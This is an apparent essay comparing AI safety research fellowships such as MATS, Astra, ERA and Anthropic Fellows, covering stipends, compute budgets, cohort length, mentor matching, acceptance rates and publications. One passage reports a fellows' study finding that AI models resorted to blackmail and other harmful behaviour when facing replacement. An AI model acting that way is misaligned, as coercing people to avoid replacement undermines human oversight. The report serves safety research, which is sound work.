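Anthropic pays far more than the others, and on different terms. In 2025 its fellows worked through an outside employment firm and had access to health insurance and a retirement plan. MATS regards its stipend as a private grant, and fellows may owe tax on it depending on where they live. The weekly rates are therefore only a rough guide to how much money fellows keep.

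Pay has risen quickly. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for the same thirteen weeks in summer 2026, so its stipend rose by more than a third in one round. The MATS rate rose by 28% between autumn 2026 and winter 2027. Pivotal offered £5,000 in summer 2025, according to its *Applications Open*, and Anthropic's weekly rate was $2,100 that autumn. Competition for applicants is one plausible reason. LASR Labs tells candidates about MATS, Pivotal, ERA and PIBBSS, and explains when LASR might suit them better. The programs may also have had more money to spend.

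### Compute, and the cost of one more fellow

Fellows who run experiments on AI models need computing time, which can cost more than the stipend. For winter 2027, MATS is offering up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical streams and up to $8,000 a month in non-technical ones. For summer 2026, it budgeted $12,000 per fellow for the whole twelve weeks, so the maximum for a technical fellow has quadrupled.

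Astra and Anthropic both budget about $15,000 a month, close to the new MATS ceiling. Anthropic runs its fellowship in collaboration with Constellation, which runs Astra. MATS may have been trying to match them, or similar experiments may cost about the same everywhere.

When MATS was raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. That summer's stipend and compute budget came to $27,000 per fellow, which would leave $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and everything else. The estimate almost certainly excludes the extension phase, because six more months at the same stipend would have cost $30,000 before housing or compute.

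Kidd's figure now looks too low for technical fellows. A fellow who used the full compute allowance in winter 2027 would spend about $48,000 on computing alone, though many will presumably spend far less.

The estimate works out to about $3,400 per fellow per week. Keeping 120 fellows for two more weeks would therefore cost roughly $800,000, or somewhat less, since flights cost the same however long people stay. MATS could instead use that money to take about 20 more fellows for the usual twelve weeks. An organiser who thinks the field mainly needs more people has a reason to keep the main phase short.

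### How the extension phase spread

Fellows can extend their stay in some of the shorter programs. The MATS extension, which dates from 2022, now pays $7,680 a month, 20% more than the main phase. A MATS fellow who extends for six months spends about nine months in the program, almost twice as long as an Astra fellow.

Pivotal now offers similar extensions, with up to six months of funding, mentorship and office space for strong projects. About 90% of those who applied in the cohort before summer 2026 got one, compared with roughly 80% at MATS. Extensions are limited to two months in Pivotal's new fellowship on defences against biological threats.

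These success rates are high, and at MATS they don't seem to result from weaker fellows choosing not to apply. Three quarters of all fellows continue and four fifths of applicants succeed, so if both figures describe similar cohorts, more than nine in ten fellows apply. The main phase therefore screens out fairly few fellows.

ERA seems more selective about extensions, since its FAQ mentions short ones "in select cases". In its call for winter 2027, ERA also offered its top fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more through its Research Scholars programme. SPAR also offers extensions to its part-time projects. LawAI, which runs a research fellowship on law and AI, allows up to five more weeks but without a mentor. LASR Labs builds its program around submitting a paper by the end and doesn't advertise an extension, though it reports that many participants have continued working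 with their supervisors.

Anthropic and Constellation both tried a program with an extension, then moved to a single longer term. Anthropic planned for its first cohort, in March 2025, to last six months. For the October 2025 cohort, it switched to about two months, with the possibility of four more "based on how well the collaboration is going". By 2026 it was offering four months. Constellation's Astra cohort of January 2026 had a three-month program followed by a three-month extension, and the next cohort had a single five-month term.

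Neither organisation seems to have explained the change publicly, but the 2025 Anthropic timetable suggests one possible reason. Fellows were to choose projects in the second half of October and hear about extensions in mid-December, so they had at most two months to show that the work was going well. Mentors learn less about a project from such an early review, and fellows don't know where they'll be living in the new year until they get the result.

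### Full-time in one place, or part-time from home

Part-time programs let newcomers keep a job or finish a degree, but research goes slowly at ten hours a week. Mikhail, who wrote a guide to these programs for aspiring technical researchers, thinks most newcomers will need several part-time fellowships before they get a strong result. They will also meet fewer people. Online, fellows mostly talk to their own mentor and team, while in a shared office they can get to know the other mentors and fellows, as well as other researchers in the building.

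*Mentor* describes SPAR participants as volunteers, and mentors can commit as little as two hours a week. SPAR doesn't pay for stipends or housing, so each extra participant costs much less, which helps explain how it could offer more than 130 projects in one round. But participants who need an income must earn it elsewhere during the program.

Full-time programs also exclude people who can't take time away from work, study or family. ERA requires people with jobs to take leave and students to arrange a break from their studies. MATS can reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week, with a proportionate stipend, for exceptionally strong candidates, but not for those who come to the US on a J-1 visa. A stipend doesn't help much if an employer won't hold a fellow's job open or the fellow has children at school in another country.

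It is less clear how much fellows gain from living near one another. Mentoring often doesn't require it. ERA's mentors give advice on a weekly video or phone call, and Pivotal expected most of its mentoring to happen online even after it moved to London. When programs bring people together, they are mainly paying for fellows to spend time with each other and with staff. MATS calls these daily interactions a core part of the experience.

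Comparing fellows' later outcomes wouldn't settle the question, because the full-time programs also choose from stronger applicants. Mikhail estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person admitted to one already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. Such people would probably do well from home too.

### Do holidays, deadlines or visas explain the length?

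A university summer holiday is long enough for ten weeks of research and some time off, and SERI and CERI both ran ten-week summer fellowships. If holidays still determined the length, cohorts at other times of year would probably be longer or shorter.

Cohort length mostly does not depend on the season. Pivotal's early 2026 cohort lasted nine weeks, from 9 February to 10 April, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*. Its summer cohort also lasted nine weeks, as did the biodefence fellowship, which ran into October. LASR's summer 2026 cohort lasted thirteen weeks, from 20 July to 16 October, which is past the start of term at most universities, and its winter cohort is the same length. ERA runs for ten weeks in both seasons. The exception is MATS, whose autumn 2026 cohort lasted ten weeks and was shorter than its summer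 one.

Holidays could still explain where the length came from, even if they no longer constrain it. An organiser who has run a nine-week summer program already has a schedule, a budget and a set of workshops for that length, and it's easier to reuse them in February than to start again.

The academic calendar has a clearer effect on part-time programs, but it pushes them toward the semester instead of the summer. SPAR's spring 2026 round ran from February to May, and the previous round ran from 15 September to 20 December 2025, roughly matching US university semesters. Students can fit a few hours of research around their courses, so SPAR doesn't need to wait for the summer.

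Conference deadlines might explain when cohorts end. The winter 2027 programs at LASR, LawAI and GovAI all finish on 9 April, and MATS finishes the next day, even though their start dates range from 11 January to 1 February. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has taken submissions in May in recent years, so fellows who finish in early April have about a month to turn a draft into a submission. LASR reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort.

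However, LawAI's fellows work on legal questions and have little reason to care about NeurIPS. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is for people interested in AI governance, most of whom probably don't care about it either. Something else must explain at least those two end dates. A May deadline also doesn't determine when a cohort should start. LASR lasts thirteen weeks whether it begins in January or July, although different conferences follow.

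LASR comes closest to explaining its exact length. Participants spend one week examining possible projects and the other twelve writing and submitting a paper. This schedule makes sense, but twelve weeks can't be the minimum for a paper, since Pivotal's fellows typically produce a paper or policy brief in nine.

Visa rules don't seem to require short programs. They affect who can come and whether fellows can work part-time much more than how long fellows stay. MATS uses J-1 visas for a twelve-week program and Astra uses them for a five-month one, as Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* confirms. LASR helps its participants get visas under Britain's Government Authorised Exchange scheme, and ERA sponsors its fellows for ten weeks. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't sponsor visas for its fellows, but it still offered them up to six months.

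The remaining practical limits are money and the time people can take away from their ordinary lives. These are good reasons to prefer three months to a year, but they don't explain why a program would last ten weeks in particular. Programs with similar budgets and applicants last anywhere from nine to thirteen weeks.

### Why Astra and Anthropic chose longer terms

Astra is partly a second step for people who have already done a shorter fellowship. In its call for the strategy and governance stream, Constellation listed MATS alumni among the junior candidates it wanted, and accepted time at ERA or Pivotal as relevant experience for mid-career applicants. It said that AI safety organisations want to hire people who think well about strategy and take the initiative, and that even graduates of established programs often fall short. The five months at Constellation were meant to help fellows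 develop these skills.

Constellation argued that fellows would gain more from five months in its building than from doing the same work elsewhere. This is a reasonable case for a further stage of training, but it supports the choice of location more than the length. Constellation didn't compare five months there with three, the length of the previous cohort before extensions.

Anthropic gave no reason for originally making its program six months long, but it wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. It also aimed the program at mid-career technical professionals. An engineer who has left a job doesn't have to return to university in the autumn, so a program that fits into a summer has little special appeal.

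Anthropic can also hire the people it trains. In 2025 it asked for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, and told them that doing well in the program might show they were a good fit. More than 35% of past fellows have since joined the company. Anthropic has an obvious reason to pay for a four-month program, because it gets more time to assess possible employees. MATS mostly trains people for other organisations, and its extension gives those employers more time to assess fellows.

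## How are fellows matched with mentors?

Anthropic chooses fellows for its own staff to supervise. Most other programs depend on mentors who work elsewhere, so their organisers must decide how much say those mentors get in who is admitted. MATS lets mentors write their own questions and rank the applicants who answer them. ERA admits fellows first and finds them mentors afterwards. The other programs fall between these two.

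One applicant went through six of these programs in a single season, starting with SPAR's autumn 2025 round, and published an account of it. The applicant had already written a first-author conference paper outside AI safety and spent a summer red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) at an insurance company. The account shows how each rule works from the applicant's side, though one person's results are little guide to anyone else's chances.

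### Choosing a mentor before admission

Since 2022, MATS applicants have applied to particular mentors. For winter 2027, applicants who got past the early stages could apply to as many streams as they liked, which they then ranked. Most streams required short answers to their own questions, though some required a research proposal. After interviews and tests, mentors ranked the applicants. MATS combines the two sets of rankings and sends each successful applicant a single offer.

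In 2024 an applicant could be accepted by several mentors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who interviewed with twelve of that summer's forty mentors, received five acceptances and then went elsewhere. Under the present rule, that decision would have left only one mentor with an empty place.

Mentors ask applicants for different things. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, sets a research task that MATS says takes about twelve hours. One governance stream, on how AI could leave people without economic power, asks applicants to sharpen one of its three project ideas or propose their own, according to MATS. Acceptance rates also vary. In winter 2023–24, the most selective mentor accepted 2.6% of applicants and the least selective accepted 33%.

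The applicant spent 13 hours on stream applications to MATS, out of 22 hours in total, and got full marks on the coding test. The only mentor who followed up was one the applicant hadn't applied to. That mentor thought the applicant might be a good fit and set a three-hour work test, but it didn't lead to an offer.

SPAR's rule is similar, but applicants choose from a list of projects, so they know what they would work on before they apply. Each project has a mentor and usually its own questions. The applicant applied to five projects and had half-hour interviews for two of them, but SPAR rejected the applicant from all five. Both interviewers had expected the applicant to get in, and they got in touch to ask what had happened. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. The applicant raised this with Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, and got a place.

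Pivotal used to work like ERA, but in March 2025 it announced a "mentor-first approach", in which people apply to one or more named researchers. It argued that projects would then be well scoped from the start, because the mentors had already thought about which contributions would be most valuable. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to find them a mentor, but it recommended that those who did also apply to ERA.

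Pivotal is the clearest case of a program replacing its own matching rule with one like MATS's. Its organisers must have known how MATS worked, since they had shared a building with MATS fellows the previous summer and some Pivotal alumni had gone on to MATS. But they justified the change on its merits and didn't credit anyone else with the idea.

### Getting in first and finding a mentor later

MARS, the part-time program in Cambridge, starts with a general application and shows its projects only to those who pass. One applicant passed, liked none of the projects, and was turned down in the second round. A general filter spares mentors from reading weak applications, but some people who pass it will not want to do any of the projects.

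Astra applicants choose a broad stream, either empirical research or strategy and governance, and the organisations that host fellows do much of the selection. For the empirical stream, Constellation lists an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, work tests and an interview. Once the program starts, the host organisations pitch projects to the fellows. In the strategy stream, screening is specific to each mentor. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* also allows a few people to pursue independent research on a topic it considers exceptionally important.

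The applicant had five hours to take an assigned topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a half-hour presentation. Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute each set an essay as well. Google DeepMind held an interview instead of setting a work test. The applicant ran out of time on the coding question, struggled to remember a research proposal from their application, and thought they had done badly. The offer came from Scott Emmons, who had not interviewed them, and they accepted it.

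LASR Labs admits participants on general ability, and they form teams before getting a project from one of the supervisors. One applicant disliked this because people with a clear research agenda can't know whether any project will suit them, and withdrew before the final interview after receiving an offer from Astra. The arrangement saves LASR's supervisors time, since supervising four people on the same problem takes less time than supervising four separate projects.

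ERA separates admission from matching most completely. It interviews about the top 20% of applicants and, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, matches fellows with mentors only after making its final offers. Fellows can suggest a mentor, but the research manager makes the final match and ERA doesn't guarantee a particular mentor. One applicant recorded answers to set questions, with thirty seconds to think and five minutes to speak, and then had an hour-long live interview with many abstract questions about AI risk. They called it their favourite application process and got an offer.

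Anthropic selects the fellows for its own fellowship, and its researchers propose and supervise the work. OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in April 2026, according to Mikhail's *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*.

| Program | What people apply to | When they get a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Streams led by a mentor or team | On admission, in most streams |
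| SPAR | Listed projects | On admission |
| Pivotal, since 2025 | One or more named mentors | On admission |
| MARS | The program, then its projects | On admission |
| Astra | A broad stream with several host organisations | By the start of the program |
| LASR Labs | The program | After forming a team |
| ERA | The program | After accepting an offer |
| Anthropic Fellows | The company | After choosing a project |

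MATS makes exceptions to its rule. Anthropic's researchers share one MATS application, so anyone who applies to their stream is a candidate for all of them, and those accepted don't get a project mentor until the second week. According to MATS, the Alignment Research Center also decides which of its researchers suits each fellow. Applicants have less need to choose between mentors in advance when those mentors work for the same organisation.

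### Why do mentors have so much power?

Mentoring takes mentors' time from research that they and MATS consider important. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. MATS therefore chose its mentors first and then looked for fellows who met the mentors' requirements. Its main reason was that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their work. It also noted that its budget, and so the number of fellows it could take, depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

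Ryan Kidd described selecting fellows as "something like a service to mentors" in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. A mentor who doesn't care about CVs or coding scores can set a research problem instead, and MATS will find contractors or build an automated process to do the first round of marking. Kidd likes this kind of test best because it is closest to the job.

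MATS selects fellows for what mentors want, which isn't always what fellows will need later. Kidd said that MATS gives little weight to broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't necessarily ask for it, and thought this might be a weakness. A fellow who knows only one area of AI safety may do good work on the mentor's project and then have trouble choosing the next one.

The mentors' power also has limits. MATS surveys a committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations about everyone who applies to be a mentor, and largely follows their ratings. It makes some other picks for variety, in case the committee is biased. Kidd said the committee tends to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though it includes many of them, which helps explain why most MATS mentors are technical. In winter 2023–24, the MATS leadership decided how many fellows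 each mentor could take, and an experienced mentor might get four before a newer one got any.

All of this assumes good mentors are hard to find. In a comment defending the program's selectiveness, Kidd wrote that becoming a researcher often requires an apprenticeship "with a scarce group of mentors". MATS found some support for this in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a field with many talented junior people and too few senior ones to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spend could not hire many juniors, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people well. These organisations preferred candidates who needed little supervision, and gave more weight to a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or publications.

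MATS has a stake in this result, since a reference from a respected mentor is one of the main things its fellows leave with. It also described the work as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews on governance than on technical research. Still, the account is plausible, and it fits Kidd's remark that one manager at Anthropic may have had 18 direct reports.

MATS had twice as many would-be mentors as it used in summer 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of supervisors. The surplus exists partly because mentoring is much less demanding than managing an employee. A MATS mentor has a research manager to help, and the arrangement ends after a few months unless both mentor and fellow want to continue. SPAR can probably offer so many projects partly because it also takes little of mentors' time. Supervisors seem to be scarce mainly where an organisation needs a long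 commitment or is particular about who they are.

### Do the programs share mentors?

In autumn 2023, MATS and Astra were recruiting for cohorts that would run in Berkeley at the same time. *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023) announced the Astra cohort, and a reader asked how to choose between the two programs. Kidd replied that Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were mentoring in both. MATS had named 13 individual mentors by then, plus a research group at New York University, so nearly a third of its individual mentors were also mentoring for Astra.

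The overlap shrank before the program began. MATS's later report on the cohort listed 23 mentors, and Hubinger was the only one of the four among them. Some MATS mentors also said they would otherwise have spent the winter mentoring for another program. The two programs were therefore competing for some of the same people, few of whom could do both at once.

More recent mentor lists share few names. Constellation lists 45 Astra mentors, 11 for empirical research and 34 for strategy and governance. *Apply to MATS 9.0* lists a dozen of the best-known mentors for that cohort, and only Shlegeris appears on both lists. A few others have worked with both programs at different times. Caspar Oesterheld, now on Astra's list, mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24. The "Mauricio" who runs a MATS stream on verifying how AI computing power is used is probably Mauricio Baker, another Astra mentor.

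These comparisons understate the overlap, because the lists are incomplete and change from cohort to cohort. The applicant's Google DeepMind interviewer was David Lindner, a former MATS mentor who isn't on Astra's current list. Emmons, who made the offer, isn't on it either.

The programs have more employers in common than individual mentors. Redwood Research and Anthropic supply mentors to both MATS and Astra, and ERA has drawn on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND. Astra has a source of its own, though, in strategy and governance, where 13 of its 34 mentors work for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. When Kidd compared the two programs in 2023, MATS had no mentors from the funder.

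MATS and Astra also cooperate on admissions. An applicant could use the same coding score and references for both, which saved about two hours and spared the referees a second request. Sharing test results takes some coordination between staff, so it is better evidence of contact between the programs than a few names appearing on both their lists.

### The research manager

MATS introduced research managers across the program in winter 2023–24, after a trial in London the previous autumn. Until then, fellows could choose to see someone from Scholar Support about planning, productivity or careers. Those staff didn't usually talk to the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might see different people, so nobody noticed when both fellows had the same problem.

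In the trial, one staff member held compulsory weekly meetings with each of Ethan Perez's fellows, asking how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the fellow needed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The staff member then wrote Perez a weekly report. Perez said the reports provided "almost all of the value" of the one-to-one check-ins with fellows, and wished they had started sooner.

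MATS asked fellows and mentors how much the new research manager role was worth to them. The median fellow said $1,000 and the median mentor $3,000, although mentors reported saving only four hours and fellows reported gaining ten. The median fellow also reported accomplishing 10% more. Ten full-time weeks are about 400 hours, so 10% would be 40 hours, four times what fellows reported gaining. Fellows may have answered both questions honestly, since the questions differ, but the estimates are too rough to show how much research managers add.

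ERA's fellows began meeting weekly with research managers a few months before the London trial. Scholar Support sessions at MATS were still optional then and mostly not about research, so ERA probably didn't get the idea of research managers from MATS. MATS could have got the idea from ERA, but it presented the role as its own answer to the gaps in Scholar Support. Kidd has also compared the division of labour to Google's, where research managers and people managers have somewhat separate jobs.

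Research managers are now common among the paid programs. Astra fellows meet one every week, as do Pivotal fellows, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*. Their powers differ somewhat between programs, however. At MATS, research managers work with pairings that mentors have already agreed to, and meet weekly with fellows and most mentors. At ERA, they choose each fellow's mentor, and many have been ERA mentors or may become one, so they can also comment on the research. A program that admits fellows before it has mentors for them needs staff who know enough about the research to make the match.

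### How hard is it to get in?

Acceptance rates for these programs run from about 1% to 20%, but they don't all measure the same thing. SPAR's 20% is for people who applied to three to five projects. In January 2026, Kidd said that about 4% or 5% of those who filled in the first MATS form got a place, compared with about 7% of those who went on to apply to streams. Kidd preferred the 7% figure, which leaves out everyone who dropped out or failed at the first stage.

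| Program | Acceptance rate | Basis | Applicant's hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | About 20% | People applying to 3–5 projects, autumn 2025 | 9 | Place, after an initial rejection |
| MARS | Below SPAR's | Mikhail's comparison | About 4 | Rejected in second round |
| MATS | About 5% | 120 places, about 2,200 applicants, summer 2026 | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 3–10% | Mikhail's estimate for full-time programs | 17.5 | Accepted |
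| LASR Labs | 3–10% | Mikhail's estimate for full-time programs | 4 | Withdrew before final interview |
| ERA | About 1% | 30 places, 3,000 candidates, winter 2026 | 3.5 | Offer |
| Anthropic Fellows | At most 1.6% | 32 places, more than 2,000 applications, autumn 2025 | – | Did not apply |

MATS has become much more selective. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%. By summer 2026 it had nearly twice as many places but about five times as many applicants.

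ERA accepts a smaller share of applicants than MATS, but it isn't necessarily harder to get into. Its first form takes about two hours and doesn't require applicants to research mentors, so more people are likely to apply. One applicant got an offer from ERA after three and a half hours of work, but none from MATS after 22 hours. A strong generalist may do better when staff judge the whole application than when a mentor is looking for someone to fit one project.

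Coding scores matter less than applicants might fear. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the fellows MATS accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, but some applicants with perfect scores didn't get in. Two mentors chose a disproportionate share of the fellows with lower scores. One of them had turned down an applicant with a perfect score, and later told MATS they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

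The applicant spent nearly 60 hours on the six applications. MATS has acknowledged that demanding questions put off some promising people, but it thinks most of its impact comes from a small number of exceptional fellows and that harder tests are better at finding them. It encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

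## What must fellows produce, and which programs ask for something else?

Fellows in a standard program write up a piece of research and present it to other researchers before the program ends. The write-up may be a machine learning paper, a policy brief or a long forum post, depending on the subject. Most Pivotal fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

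Anthropic gives two examples from its program. In one project, fellows found that AI models from several companies resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Another project studied "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up traits from seemingly unrelated data. A model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only when the two shared a base model.

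### From distillations to conference papers

The first MATS participants had a more modest task, which was to write distillations of existing research that Evan Hubinger had picked, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). This suited people who had only just finished a reading group because a distillation doesn't need a new result, but it also doesn't show an employer that the writer can produce new results. When SERI invited applications for the winter of 2022–23, it offered an independent research project instead.

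For a while, fellows mostly published their research as blog posts. When MATS surveyed its early alumni, 68% had published alignment work during or since the program. Posts on LessWrong, a discussion site popular in the field, were the most common form, and 45% had written one.

By the winter of 2023–24, MATS was grading fellows' work. MATS alumni marked the research plans, and the audience helped score the final presentations. MATS reported median scores of 76 out of 100 for the plans and 86 for the presentations. MATS also asked mentors whether their fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and the mentors said yes for 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed. MATS reported that in the extension phase that followed, research managers in London concentrated on helping fellows prepare conference submissions. Fellows therefore often finish their papers during the extension.

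LASR Labs instead requires the paper by the end of the program. It can be a preprint, which needs no peer review, or a paper for a conference workshop, where reviewing is usually lighter than at the main conference. LASR Labs contrasts its approach with programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration, a description that fits MATS fairly well.

The pressure to have something to show at the end can discourage deep work. One MATS mentor looked at the posters at the end of a recent cohort and thought a large majority of the projects were rather shallow, while accepting that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. The mentor saw a problem with incentives, because a mentor may want a fellow to spend the time thinking carefully, but the fellow's career will benefit most from a project that other people can easily assess. For the next cohort, this mentor looked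 for people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program.

### How much do fellows publish?

As of September 2026, MATS had helped produce more than 220 publications with over 19,000 citations, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Its h-index was 59, meaning 59 of the publications had at least 59 citations each. With 631 participants since 2021, that is about one publication for every three participants.

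"Helped to produce" covers a wide range of contributions. MATS features a paper on sycophancy (the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear) that has 19 authors, only one of whom MATS identifies as its fellow. MATS also counts a contribution to a best paper at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, among the outputs of its summer 2024 cohort. The conference took place that July and chose its papers months earlier, so most of the work must have predated the cohort.

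LASR Labs reports its results by team and by venue. In August 2026, it listed three papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference, including one oral presentation, and a best paper award at a 2025 ICML workshop. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, told prospective applicants that workshops or conferences had accepted papers from four of the five groups in 2023. That is a high rate, but each team of four shares one paper, so comparing it with MATS's total divided by its number of participants would be misleading.

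A better measure is the share of fellows who have published anything. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives this share for five cohorts. It assigns each fellow to the last phase they took part in, so its figures can separate fellows who left after the main phase from those who continued into the extension.

| Cohort | Published, main phase only | Published, with extension |
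|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

The figure for winter 2026 is low mostly because those fellows had had only about six months to publish. The data also cover only 75 of the roughly 90 fellows who took part in summer 2024.

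In all four earlier cohorts, fellows who did the extension were more likely to have published. The extra months of funding and support probably helped, but these fellows also needed their mentors' endorsement to get an extension, so they may have been stronger to begin with.

Even before they arrived, some fellows were also more likely than others to go on to publish. Using application data alone, MATS's model could rank a fellow who later published above one who didn't about three times out of four. That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because MATS built and tested the model on the same fellows. For the two most recent cohorts in the data, the strongest predictor was the applicant's existing publication record. The publication rates therefore partly reflect whom MATS admits.

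### What do the project lists show about copying?

Programs might resemble one another in the subjects fellows work on as well as in the kind of output they expect. Pranjal Garg examined these subjects in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* in December 2026. Garg had read many project descriptions while spending months applying for short-term AI safety research posts, mostly without success. To see where the field is "betting" on training its next researchers, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labelled each with its research themes.

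This is a sensible way to find out what senior researchers want newcomers to work on. It is much weaker evidence of whether organisers copy one another, because mentors set most of the projects. If the MATS and SPAR lists lean towards the same subjects, the most likely reason is that the two programs draw on some of the same people. Organisers have some influence through their choice of mentors, but a list of projects doesn't show how they made that choice.

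Mentors can also skew a program's research heavily toward one topic without its organisers planning it. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of MATS presentations featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Any program that recruited from the same pool of mentors that year would probably have produced a lot of interpretability research too.

Counting listings can also mislead, because they differ in size. A MATS stream may take several full-time fellows, while a SPAR project may need only five hours a week from each participant. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, enough to dominate a simple count across the four programs. Themes also overlap, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, SPAR labels one project, on detecting signs of deception inside a model before it acts, as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

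Finding evidence of copying would require following the lists over several years. A new subject that appeared first at MATS and later in a program with entirely different mentors would be stronger evidence than a similar mix of subjects in a single season. ERA would be a useful addition because its applicants have traditionally proposed their own projects, so their subjects depend less on who the mentors are.

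### The same format with a different output

GovAI uses almost the same format for research on governments and companies. Its fellows spend three months on a governance research project under a supervisor, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). The 2026 cohorts ran from January to April in Britain and from June to August in Washington, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also runs a fellowship in this area. GovAI was training governance researchers before MATS existed, so its similar format is not evidence that the MATS model spread from technical research into governance.

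GovAI has since made a bigger change by adding an "Applied Track" in London to its summer 2027 fellowship. The track is for people who work in communications, policy, operations or program management, as Larkin notes, rather than mainly in research.

PIBBSS recruits from other disciplines, which changes who does the research more than what they produce. By its third cohort, which ran from June to September 2024, it was attracting more senior academics, and it credited their seniority with more sophisticated and complete work. One mentor rated a fellow's output as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability), judging someone from another discipline by the field's ordinary standards.

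A newer PIBBSS residency for mathematicians, run with the research organisation Iliad, asks for a detailed research proposal instead of a paper, according to *PIBBSS research residency 2026*. Residents spend six weeks with a mentor, and Iliad then helps them submit the proposal to outside funders, who could pay for a new research group. Six weeks is too short to produce most new mathematics, but it may be enough for an experienced mathematician to find a problem worth several years of work.

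In autumn 2026, MATS launched a founding and field-building track, in which fellows build a new organisation or project while others do research. Like the researchers, they apply to streams and have mentors. MATS says it added the track because organisations increasingly lack managers, promising ideas outnumber the people to lead them, and the available money is growing faster than the field's capacity to spend it.

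Fellows' work on this track depends heavily on the mentor. In one stream, they spend the first week or two deciding what to build and the rest of the program building it. Halcyon, which invests in safety organisations and makes grants to them, expects founders to bring only rough ideas but wants them to start building. One mentor has no personal interest in publishing papers but will support a fellow who wants to.

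Not every fellow on the track is a founder. Halcyon also wants generalists to go through its database of thousands of people and match them with organisations that need staff. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems, wants people to run events and help with communications. This work is useful experience, but it is more like a short-term job at the mentor's organisation than an attempt to start a new one.

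### Programs that drop more of the format

Ten weeks of working alongside other fellows doesn't suit some careers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide that sorts programs by career track and level of readiness, describes Horizon as a program of placements in Washington. Talos, which works on AI policy in Europe, also places fellows with host organisations. These programs select people in groups, but the fellows spend most of their time in different offices. They mainly produce whatever their host needs, and the people they work for take over much of the mentor's role.

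The Tarbell Fellowship is a similar programme for journalists who cover AI. Its fellows write for news organisations, so editors and readers, rather than conference reviewers, judge their work.

The MATS Residency differs from the fellowship in its length and in the mentor's role. Residents receive a salary to pursue their own research agenda for 6 to 24 months, with advisers rather than mentors directing the work. They must spend at least a third of that time at a MATS office. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year across three intakes.

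MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three options for residents. Bridge is for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, Anchor is for long independent research agendas, and Incubation is for people who may want to start an organisation. Anchor applicants must explain why two years as a staff researcher would suit them better than a doctorate or another research post. MATS says they don't need peer-reviewed publications or previous experience in AI safety.

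The Residency also uses milestones, but they recur. Residents divide their research into blocks, and at the end of each they submit their work, the evidence it has produced and their aims for the next block to a panel of staff and advisers. MATS says the panel looks for demonstrated progress and evidence it can check. Anchor residents also get detailed feedback on the second year at their twelve-month review. In *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS also promises residents research management, which the fellowship had already made standard.

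This partly addresses the mentor's worry about shallow projects. A resident with two years can try something that may produce nothing presentable in the first three months. But residents must still satisfy a panel at regular intervals, so they may choose safer questions.

Other programs differ mainly in whom they admit. The BASE Fellowship comes from Black in AI Safety and Ethics. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. Both came out of the Generator Residency, another recent program for people who want to build the field without becoming researchers. Recruiting a particular group needn't change the format or the output, and may only help more of the right people see that a program is meant for them.

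| Program | Main output | Was the cohort format kept? |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | Governance research | Yes |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Research that draws on other disciplines | Yes |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | Research proposal | Mostly, but for six weeks |
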